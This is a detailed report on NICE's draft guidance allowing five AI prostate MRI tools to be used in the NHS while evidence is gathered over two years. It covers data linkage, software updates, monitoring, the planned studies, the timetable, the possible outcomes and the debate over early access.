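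| Cancer Waiting Times data set | Dates of referral, diagnosis or all-clear, and treatment | What the scan showed |
| National cancer registry and National Prostate Cancer Audit | Diagnosed cancers, their stage and treatment | Men in whom doctors found no cancer |

A sixth source, the national Diagnostic Imaging Dataset, collects the dates of requests, scans and reports from hospitals' radiology systems. It would help compare reporting times between hospitals, but it doesn't contain the radiologist's findings.

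The national collections all predate the five tools, so they probably do not record which men had an AI-assisted reading. A maker would have to add that from each hospital's own records. The most important details are whether the software processed the scan, which version did so, and whether the radiologist opened the result before reporting. Without the last detail, researchers could credit or blame the software for reports by radiologists who had not opened its result.

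Researchers then have to join the records, usually by NHS number. Prabhakar Rajan told the Science Media Centre that AI should be evaluated "as part of the whole prostate cancer pathway", and no single record covers all of it. Links can fail when a man has his scan at a community diagnostic centre and his biopsy at a hospital run by another trust. If this happens more often in one group than in another, the comparison between them is biased.

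Searching the registry for all the men with clear scans, as in FORE AI, could also reveal some of the cancers that the scans missed. This is worth doing even though many of those cancers will not appear within two years.

Colonoscopy researchers have an easier start, because the National Endoscopy Database already collects data on examinations. Even so, NICE warned the companies to contact national registries proactively so that data-sharing agreements would be in place. It also asked for data on ethnicity and an analysis of any differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. If the prostate plan includes the same request, it will help in assessing fairness, which the published list of outcomes does not cover.

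### Hospital IT, consent and security

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that AI should work as seamlessly as possible within a hospital's archive and reporting system. NICE cited that advice in the scope and noted that the cost of installing the tools may vary with the equipment a hospital already has. Equipment also affects the evidence, because hospitals with good systems can join a study quickly and the early results will tend to come from them. The committee hoped the tools would most help places without specialist radiologists, and some of these may also have the weakest IT.

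The scope also warned that a company's bespoke software could tie a hospital to that company. A hospital acting as a study site should therefore make sure it can export the software's marks and scores in a usable form. Otherwise the evidence could become inaccessible if the contract ended or the company closed.

Two of the five tools, DeepHealth Prostate and QP-Prostate, run only in the cloud, so the images have to leave the hospital's computers. NICE listed the questions this raises, including who owns the data, who might access them and whether anyone could identify a patient after his name is removed. For the colonoscopy tools, NICE required approval under NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a set of checks including clinical safety, data protection and security. A similar condition would be a sensible minimum for prostate MRI, but meeting it would not by itself give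 a maker the right to use patients' records for research.

Whether patients are asked for consent depends on the type of study. A trial that assigns patients to different kinds of reading would normally ask for it. A study of existing records may be able to use anonymised data, or obtain special approval where asking each patient is impractical. Patients in England can also opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning. The draft colonoscopy plan said that, as part of informed consent, patients should understand that data would be collected to fill the gaps in the evidence.

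Requiring consent protects patients but can skew the results. If older men, or men from one ethnic group, decline more often, the study will contain too few of them. Researchers should report how many people declined and, where the rules allow, how they differed from those who took part.

### Software that changes during the study

Updating the software during a study makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a maker plans to include 600 men with significant cancer and releases a new version halfway through. If the measured sensitivity is 90%, the margin of error for all 600 is about 2.4 percentage points either way. If the versions have to be analysed separately, with 300 men each, the margin for each rises to about 3.4 points. Pooling them keeps the smaller margin but gives an average sensitivity that may not be accurate for either version.

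The maker has three ways to deal with this, none of them perfect:

- It can freeze the version used at the study sites. The result is clear, but hospitals may miss an improvement, and by the end the tested version may no longer be on sale.
- It can update the software and record the version used for every scan, which is more realistic but needs more patients.
- It can run the new version on scans already in the study. This shows how the software's marks have changed, though not how radiologists would respond to them.

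Combining the second and third is probably best for a small update. A version that changes how the software finds cancer needs new readings by radiologists. In the draft colonoscopy plan, NICE told companies to report significant software changes and any new safety concerns as soon as possible. For prostate MRI, NICE said in the scope that the relevance of evidence on older versions should be examined. Earlier studies can therefore still be useful after an update, but the maker should be ready to show that they apply to the new version.

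Performance can also drift when the software stays the same, for instance after a hospital replaces a scanner. The scope refers hospitals to the RCR's guidance on monitoring AI after installation and reporting safety problems.

A simple monitoring system could track the share of scans the software flags, the share it fails to process, how often radiologists disagree with it and how often biopsies of flagged men find significant cancer. If the share of flagged scans rose from 45% to 60% in the month after a scanner upgrade, the hospital would have reason to investigate. The rise would not prove a fault, because the men scanned that month might have been at higher risk. Biopsy results some weeks later would help to show which explanation was right. An increase in missed cancers would be harder to detect, although having a radiologist reread a random sample of cleared scans without AI would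 help.

If a fault harms a patient, staff should report it to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, as NICE reminds them in the colonoscopy guidance. That scheme depends on someone recognising the problem, whereas monitoring can find a pattern that no single case would reveal.

Radiologists' performance may also change during the study. Experts fear that radiologists who rely on the software will lose some of their skill, which would make their readings without it worse. The gap between AI-assisted reading and standard care would then widen, and the software would appear to be improving when in fact standard care had got worse. Researchers could detect this by testing the same radiologists without AI on a fixed set of scans at the beginning and end of the study. A hospital could also use the results to judge how it would cope if the software failed or lost NICE's support.

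### Work that could supply the evidence

Some relevant projects were planned or under way before NICE published its draft.

| Project | Design | Size | Last reported status | Outcomes it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS pilot of Pi | Use in hospitals, with a one-day pathway at Leeds | About 10,000 scans, up to 15 hospitals | Announced October 2025; Leeds pathway planned for 2026 | Waiting times and workflow; biopsies and accuracy with suitable comparisons |
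| QP-Prostate deployment | Use in hospitals | Seven UK hospitals | Announced by Quibim | Workflow and waiting times, if someone evaluates them |
| US study of AI-Rad Companion | Radiologist alone, radiologist with AI, and AI alone | One centre | Recruiting in March 2026 | Accuracy |
| PARADIGM | Software and radiologist assess each scan independently | 45 centres in 14 countries had expressed interest | Recruitment due to begin in early 2026 | Accuracy of the software alone |

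The pilot of Pi comes closest to what NICE wants, because it takes place in the NHS and includes many kinds of hospital. Health Tech World reported that the hospitals would be in Yorkshire, Manchester, the southwest and the east of England. NHS England is paying, so the pilot depends less on money from Lucida Medical, Pi's maker, than a company study would.

The rapid pathway that Digital Health described at Leeds changes the appointments as well as the software, so the value of the evidence depends on what the organisers compare. If the other hospitals keep their usual appointments, comparing their waits before and after adopting Pi would give a better estimate of the software's own effect. The results from Leeds would then show what a hospital can gain by reorganising its clinics around the software. To assess accuracy, the organisers would also need radiologists to record their scores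 for at least some of the scans before seeing Pi's output.

Quibim has a head start because its software, deployed through the Small Business Research Initiative, is already connected to NHS archives and has staff who know how to use it. To turn that deployment into a study, Quibim would still need a comparison and a way to collect biopsy results, and those seven hospitals would be the obvious places to begin.

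The US study could show whether AI-Rad Companion changes radiologists' accuracy at the one centre taking part. Siemens Healthineers would still need NHS data on waiting times and workflow, which depend heavily on how a hospital organises its work.

PARADIGM compares software with radiologists instead of testing it as an aid to them. It is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the software is worse than radiologists by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that radiologists find significant cancer in 30% of men and the software in 29%, and that the trial allows a shortfall of five percentage points. If the plausible range for the difference runs from four points worse to two points better, the software passes, even though it might find significant cancer in 40 fewer men per 1,000 than radiologists would.

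A pass would matter a great deal to anyone who wants software to read scans alone, but NICE's assessment doesn't cover that use. The trial keeps the two readings separate, so it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the software.

PARADIGM could still set an upper limit on the benefit. If the software flags 20 significant cancers that the radiologists did not, its flags could have helped them find at most 20 more. They would gain fewer if they dismissed some of those flags, and might miss cancers they would otherwise have found if they trusted the software's all-clears. The results would count directly towards one of the five recommendations only if the trial tests one of the five tools.

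In March, NICE listed only PARADIGM and the US study as ongoing, and didn't name ProstatID or DeepHealth Prostate in connection with either. Neither product was on its list of tools already in NHS use. Their makers, Bot Image and DeepHealth, may therefore have to find their first NHS customers and their study sites at the same time. A hospital is less likely to buy a tool that has no NHS evidence, but the maker can't produce that evidence until a hospital agrees to use it. The companies could address this by offering the software free to the first study sites.

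## The two-year limit and what happens to each tool at the end

A maker that still has to find its first NHS hospital will spend part of the two years searching. NICE's period for the colonoscopy tools included time to set up studies, install the software, analyse the data and report the results. The two years for the prostate tools will probably cover the same steps.

### When the period starts and ends

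The two years have not begun. They should start when NICE publishes the final prostate guidance, because NICE counts its normal three-year limit for closing evidence gaps from publication. NICE also published its final colonoscopy plan, *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), on the same day as the guidance it supports, and set the makers' first deadline relative to that date.

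The original schedule points to final prostate guidance in late January 2027, but the colonoscopy project suggests a slightly later date. Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier* (2025) covered the draft colonoscopy guidance on 24 November 2025, and the final version followed just under four months later, on 19 March 2026. The same interval would put the prostate guidance in mid-February 2027.

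Comments on the draft could delay it further. Under NICE's process rules, a substantial change to the recommendations can lead to a second consultation. Stakeholders then have 21 days to challenge the final draft, and NICE can take another 21 days to examine a challenge. They can challenge it only for a factual error or a breach of process, so a maker cannot do so just because it disagrees with the committee's judgement.

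If NICE publishes at the end of January 2027, the two years will end at the end of January 2029, and hospitals may use the tools throughout. Healthcare Today reported that hospitals could use them only "following" the period, but then use would start in 2029, when the evidence from that use is already due.

The calendar below is illustrative. It assumes publication at the end of January 2027 and progress checks like those for colonoscopy.

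| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| February to July 2027 | Makers write protocols and sign contracts and data-sharing agreements; hospitals install the software and train staff |
| By end of July 2027 | NICE confirms that agreements are in place |
| August 2027 to July 2028 | Study hospitals scan patients and record the readings |
| January 2028 | NICE makes its yearly check |
| August to October 2028 | Researchers follow the last patients through biopsy and diagnosis |
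| November 2028 to January 2029 | Makers analyse the results and submit them |
| From February 2029 | NICE reviews the evidence |

Only 12 of the 24 months are for scanning. If each hospital does 1,000 scans a year, three hospitals could supply the 2,030 scans needed for a study in which every scan is read with and without AI. They would finish in just over eight months, so they could start almost four months late. Comparing sensitivity between two separate groups would require 9,000 scans, which would take nine hospitals the full 12 months and leave no room for delay.

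NICE's review will also take time. The manual allows about ten weeks for scoping and 12 to 30 weeks for the assessment before the committee makes its recommendations. According to NICE's project page, the current assessment began on 19 January 2026 and final publication was due on 12 November, almost ten months later. A review of that length starting in February 2029 would produce new advice in late November. It could well take longer, because the current assessment is for early use, and those typically follow a shorter process than others.

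This could leave hospitals without clear advice for most of 2029. In the final colonoscopy guidance, NICE allows use during the evidence generation period and promises a review afterwards, but the recommendations do not cover the months in between. For the prostate tools, NICE could avoid this problem by stating that its existing advice applies until new advice replaces it. It could also start work on the new scope before the makers submit their results.

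### What two years can show

In the illustrative calendar, a man scanned at the start of August 2027 has 15 months of follow-up when the analysis begins, while a man scanned at the end of July 2028 has only three.

| Outcome | When it usually becomes clear | Likely state of the evidence in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time and technical failures | The day of the scan | Complete |
| Biopsies and the cancers they find | Weeks | Nearly complete |
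| Waits for a diagnosis or all-clear | Weeks, sometimes months | Nearly complete |
| Biopsy complications | Weeks | Nearly complete |
| Quality of life after treatment | Months to years | Early results, mostly from men scanned in 2027 |
| Cancers missed on the scan | Often years, unless the study offers extra biopsies | Mostly missing |
| Survival | Many years | Too early to be useful |

NICE gave the colonoscopy tools four years, which is longer than the manual normally allows. NICE said this was because it wanted to know whether AI changes the number of bowel cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy, which clinical advisers thought would take three years of follow-up.

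pharmaphorum reported the two years for prostate MRI without giving a reason, but its list of required outcomes suggests one. Apart from patient outcomes, everything on the list can be measured within weeks or months of a scan.

With a two-year limit, NICE will get an answer much sooner, but the answer will be weakest on missed cancers. A bowel cancer that appears after a colonoscopy may be one that the doctor missed, and the closest equivalent here is prostate cancer in a man whose scan seemed clear. Replacing the three months of follow-up in the illustrative calendar with three years would extend it from 24 months to 57.

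Even four years is tight for colonoscopy, because three years of follow-up leave 12 months for everything else. NICE warned companies that they would need to start collecting data efficiently.

### Progress checks

NICE checks on makers during any evidence generation period, on a schedule set in each plan. For colonoscopy, it contacts the companies within six months to confirm that agreements are in place to generate the evidence. It then contacts them every year to confirm that they are collecting and analysing the data as planned. The draft of that plan had the same intervals. NICE will probably use them for prostate MRI too, although press coverage of the prostate draft doesn't mention them.

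A two-year period would leave few chances to rescue a failing study. After the six-month check, NICE would make one yearly check, in January 2028, and the next would fall when the results are due. The colonoscopy tools will have three yearly checks before their period ends.

Suppose three hospitals have scanned only 900 men by January 2028, when they should have scanned 1,500. At that rate they would finish with 1,800, short of the 2,030 they need. A fourth hospital working at the same pace could bring the total to 2,100, but only if it started almost at once. A maker that waited until the yearly check before looking for a fourth hospital would probably be too late.

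The colonoscopy companies must also warn NICE as soon as possible of any substantial risk that they won't collect the evidence as planned. If data collection will finish late, they should contact NICE to arrange an extension.

In its colonoscopy plan, NICE says it "will withdraw the guidance" if the companies do not meet the monitoring conditions, but in the guidance itself it says it "may revise or withdraw" its advice. For the prostate tools, revision would be fairer if only one company failed to meet the conditions, because NICE could remove that product and keep the other four.

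A company that expects bad results cannot get its product withdrawn from NICE's guidance just by asking. If the company ignores a request for evidence, the product stays in the assessment and the missing information may count against it.

### How the period can end

Under the principles set out in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, tools that complete an evidence generation period are then assessed for routine use. Plausible potential was enough for the five tools in 2026, but passing the assessment in 2029 will require evidence that they work and are worth their price.

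NICE will judge the tools against conditions in the NHS in 2029. Prices may have fallen by then, hospitals may have hired more specialist radiologists, or many may have switched to biparametric scans. Even if a tool delivers exactly the improvement its maker predicted in 2026, standard care may have improved as well.

The table sets out the main possible results. The last column is inferred from NICE's general rules and the colonoscopy documents.

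| Result | What hospitals may do | When it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Continue to pay from core NHS funding, with no fixed end date | Good evidence of benefit at an acceptable cost |
| A longer evidence generation period | Continue on the existing conditions | Data are late but still likely to close the gaps |
| More research | Use the tool only with money from the maker, research or non-core sources | Results are inconclusive or evidence is missing |
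| Should not be used | Stop using it | The tool is unsafe, does not work well enough or costs too much for what it does |
| Withdrawal during the two years | No longer rely on NICE's advice to justify the purchase | The maker does not arrange or deliver the evidence |

NICE's extensions are for data that arrive late. It is less clear whether a tool could get a second conditional recommendation after a full review, because under NICE's manual these recommendations last for a fixed period and lead to a reassessment for routine use. NICE can also pause an assessment if results from a relevant study are due soon, which would help a maker whose data were only a few months late.

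NICE may reach different decisions about different uses of the same tool. For colonoscopy, it allowed CADDIE and three other programs to help detect polyps, but said they should be used only in research to judge whether a polyp might be cancerous. It could similarly support a prostate tool for marking suspicious areas and ask for more research on triage.

#### Unfavourable, inconclusive and missing evidence

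Suppose one maker studies 610 men with significant cancer. Radiologists find 13 of the cancers only with AI and 31 only without it. Sensitivity is about three percentage points lower with the software, with a plausible range of about one to five points lower. This evidence is unfavourable because it suggests the software makes radiologists miss cancers.

A second maker studies only 200 men with significant cancer. Radiologists find ten of the cancers only with AI and four only without it, so sensitivity is three percentage points higher with the software. The plausible range runs from about half a point lower to more than six points higher, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive. A larger study could show whether the software improves sensitivity.

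If a third maker never finishes its study, nobody can tell how good its software is. NICE has good reason to treat an unfinished study at least as strictly as an inconclusive one. Otherwise, a maker that saw poor early results could do better by abandoning its study than by completing it.

### Contracts and patients already scanned

If NICE decides that a tool needs more research, a hospital may still owe money under its contract. A five-year licence signed in February 2027 would run until the end of January 2032. If NICE changed its advice at the end of November 2029, the remaining 26 months would cost about £54,000 at the invented price used earlier (£25 a scan for 1,000 scans a year). If the contract allowed cancellation with three months' notice, the hospital would owe £6,250 instead.

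A contract for exactly two years would expire before NICE had finished its review, so the hospital would have to renew or disconnect the software without knowing the result. A three-year contract with a break clause after NICE's decision would fit the likely timetable better.

Patients already diagnosed with prostate cancer would have little reason to doubt the diagnosis, whatever NICE decides, because a radiologist read the scan and a pathologist found cancer in the biopsy. Unfavourable evidence would matter more to men who were given the all-clear, since the software might have led a radiologist to dismiss a real tumour.

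In the illustrative hospital, 300 of every 1,000 men have significant cancer. If the software lowered sensitivity from 90% to 87% and left specificity at 60%, radiologists would clear 459 of every 1,000 men, including 39 with significant cancer. Without the software, they would have missed 30. Rereading all 459 scans at ten minutes each would take about 77 hours and would find only some of the 39. The hospital could start with men whose PSA density was high, if its records showed which scans were read with AI.

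If the evidence on a tool is inconclusive or missing, there is no particular reason to recall men whose scans were read as clear with it. They would need the same follow-up as other men with clear scans.

### What happened to earlier tools

NICE has used this approach for other kinds of AI. In draft guidance in 2023, it proposed that hospitals use nine products that outline organs and tumours on scans for radiotherapy planning. According to HTN's *NICE draft guidance recommends AI technologies to increase contouring efficiency* (2023), NICE lacked robust data on current practice, costs and time saved, and wanted three years of further evidence before a full analysis. Comments on the draft closed on 25 August 2023. If the final version followed that autumn, the three years ended in autumn 2026.

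That makes the radiotherapy project the best available test of what NICE does when a period ends. NICE does not appear to have published the result of a review yet, so there is no track record for estimating how many of the prostate tools it will continue to recommend.

The other examples are newer or less comparable. Practical Patient Care described a draft that allowed four tools to help clinicians find broken bones on X-rays in urgent care while more evidence was gathered. The six colonoscopy tools have until March 2030. For AI that reads chest X-rays, NICE set no review date and said it would look again if new evidence was likely to change its recommendations. Without a deadline, advice can stay the same for years because nobody completes a study. The two-year limit for the prostate tools should make that less likely.

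NICE's draft on MRI fusion biopsy systems let existing users continue despite weak evidence. NICE thought the systems might find more high-grade cancers, but the studies had found too few of these cancers to be sure, and none of the studies was from the UK or of high quality. If the evidence on the AI tools is inconclusive in 2029, the committee could reach a similar compromise, especially if many hospitals have installed one of them by then.

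### The prospects of the five tools

#### Tools already in NHS use

**Pi** has the best chance of producing enough NHS data on time, because its publicly funded pilot doesn't have to wait for the final guidance. The main risk is that the pilot produces plenty of data but doesn't clearly answer NICE's questions. Digital Health covered the plans almost a year before NICE published its draft, so the organisers designed the pilot without knowing exactly what NICE would ask for.

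**QP-Prostate** is also well placed, provided that Quibim sets up a study with paired readings. At the illustrative rate, its seven hospitals would scan 7,000 men a year, far more than such a study needs.

**AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR** comes from Siemens Healthineers, which has faced a similar demand for evidence before, because its AI-Rad Companion Organs RT was one of the nine radiotherapy products. The evidence it produced then would be a useful guide to what it might do for the prostate tool. The main gap in this tool's evidence is still NHS data on waiting times and workflow.

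#### Tools that still need a first NHS hospital

If the makers of ProstatID and DeepHealth Prostate still have no NHS hospital when the guidance becomes final, they will have to find one, agree a price, connect the software and train radiologists before they can collect any data. If this took a year instead of six months, only six months of scanning would remain in the illustrative calendar, and the paired study would need five hospitals instead of three.

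DeepHealth first needs regulatory approval for ProstateAI, which NICE listed as still awaiting approval in March. If ProstateAI is still unapproved when the two years begin, DeepHealth could start with Quantib Prostate, which has a CE mark, but NICE might then question whether the results apply to ProstateAI, the newer version.

The company does have some advantages. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of RadNet, according to Imaging Technology News, and RadNet might help to pay for studies. The company's recent research on avoidable biopsies also gives it a clear question to test in a prospective NHS study.

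ProstatID has a UKCA mark, so Bot Image can look for hospitals without waiting for approval. However, its instructions exclude men with metal hip replacements and some others. If one man in ten were unsuitable, the study would need to scan about 2,260 men to get 2,030 usable scans.

A maker without a large parent company could find the cost of evidence a greater obstacle than its software's performance. Respondents to NICE's consultation on its HealthTech manual said that the sector has many small and medium-sized firms, for which generating evidence is a particular challenge (*Consultation comments and responses*). NICE might therefore stop recommending a good product because its maker ran out of money.

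#### Whether one tool's evidence can count for another

Under NICE's usual rule, Bot Image cannot use Pi's accuracy results as evidence for ProstatID. For colonoscopy tools, for example, NICE said that the other companies should ideally carry out their own accuracy studies, even though the FORE AI study of CADDIE was planned.

One tool's results are easier to apply to the others when they concern what happens after the scan. If the Pi pilot showed that men reach a biopsy sooner when radiologists read the most urgent scans first, that finding might apply to any tool that ranked scans equally well. Each maker would still have to show that its own ranking was accurate.

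Under the colonoscopy plan, NICE accepted all six tools even though none had any evidence on cancer rates after colonoscopy or on how doctors then managed their patients. For EndoScreener and MAGENTIQ-COLO, it also recorded no evidence on the type and size of the polyps they helped to find. The makers must close these gaps before the tools can be used routinely. ProstatID and DeepHealth Prostate could likewise start the two years with little NHS evidence, but they would need more by the end.

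### What could change for hProstate and mdprostate

NICE can change a tool's recommendation between the draft and the final guidance. In the colonoscopy draft, it listed CADDIE among the products that needed more research on detecting polyps. In the final guidance four months later, CADDIE was one of the six products that hospitals could use.

What hProstate and mdprostate need depends on why the committee left them out. In the colonoscopy project, three tools had too little evidence of effectiveness, and cost effectiveness could not be estimated for a fourth, ENDOANGEL. A company can supply a missing price more easily than a missing study, and NICE accepts updated costs during the consultation on a draft. The three weeks first planned for comments on the prostate draft would have ended on 13 November, so a company that had not sent its price by then has probably missed the chance.

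The mediaire and hevi AI tools could also return in 2029, because NICE can add products when it updates guidance. Its colonoscopy plan set out the minimum evidence a newcomer would need, which covered the same three gaps that the accepted tools had to address. The two companies should therefore design their studies around the five outcomes required of their competitors. They will have to do so without hospitals paying for the software from core funding, but they will not face progress checks or a January 2029 deadline.

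hevi AI has an extra step if it has not yet given NICE the details of hProstate that were missing in March. Without them, NICE can't judge whether a study reflects the proper use of the product.

### The argument over early access

Some people will object that the NHS finds it hard to stop using a technology once it has started. By late 2029 a hospital may have used its tool for almost three years. It will have connected the software to its archive, trained its staff and perhaps planned its rota around faster reading. If its radiologists have lost some of their skill, removing the software could leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. Managers would then have good local reasons to keep the tool, even if nobody had shown that it was beneficial.

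One argument for early access is that only routine use can provide some of the evidence, such as the effect on waiting times. Delay would also withhold the tools' benefits from patients if they work. Anastasia Chalkidou of NICE told Digital Health that the colonoscopy tools could be used now "because they show real promise" while NICE gathered detailed evidence.

A simple calculation shows how the two arguments interact. Assume that a good tool helps patients each year as much as a bad one harms them, and ignore the price. Let B be the number of years by which early access brings forward the use of a good tool, and H the number of years for which it exposes patients to a bad one. Early access is then worthwhile if the probability that the tool is good exceeds:

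H ÷ (H + B)

If NICE reaches the right decision three years after the start and hospitals follow it immediately, H and B are both three, and the probability has to exceed 50%. If hospitals keep using a bad tool for two more years, H rises to five and the threshold to about 63%. But without early access, fewer hospitals would be using the software, so the evidence might take two years longer to arrive. B would then also be five, and the threshold would fall back to 50%.

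The objection is therefore a reason to demand more confidence at the start and to make the tools easier to remove, but it does not by itself justify refusing them. Hospitals can sign short contracts and have radiologists regularly read some scans without AI. NICE could state in its final guidance what will happen if the results are inconclusive, since that is when hospitals are most likely to keep using a tool out of habit.

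The balance also differs between the tools. Pi, QP-Prostate and AI-Rad Companion were already used in NHS hospitals before NICE gave any advice, so refusing to recommend them would not have avoided the problem of withdrawal. It would also have removed an incentive for their makers to collect better evidence. Hospitals do not yet depend on ProstatID or DeepHealth Prostate and may come to do so, but these two tools will be the easiest to remove if only a few hospitals adopt them in the next two years.
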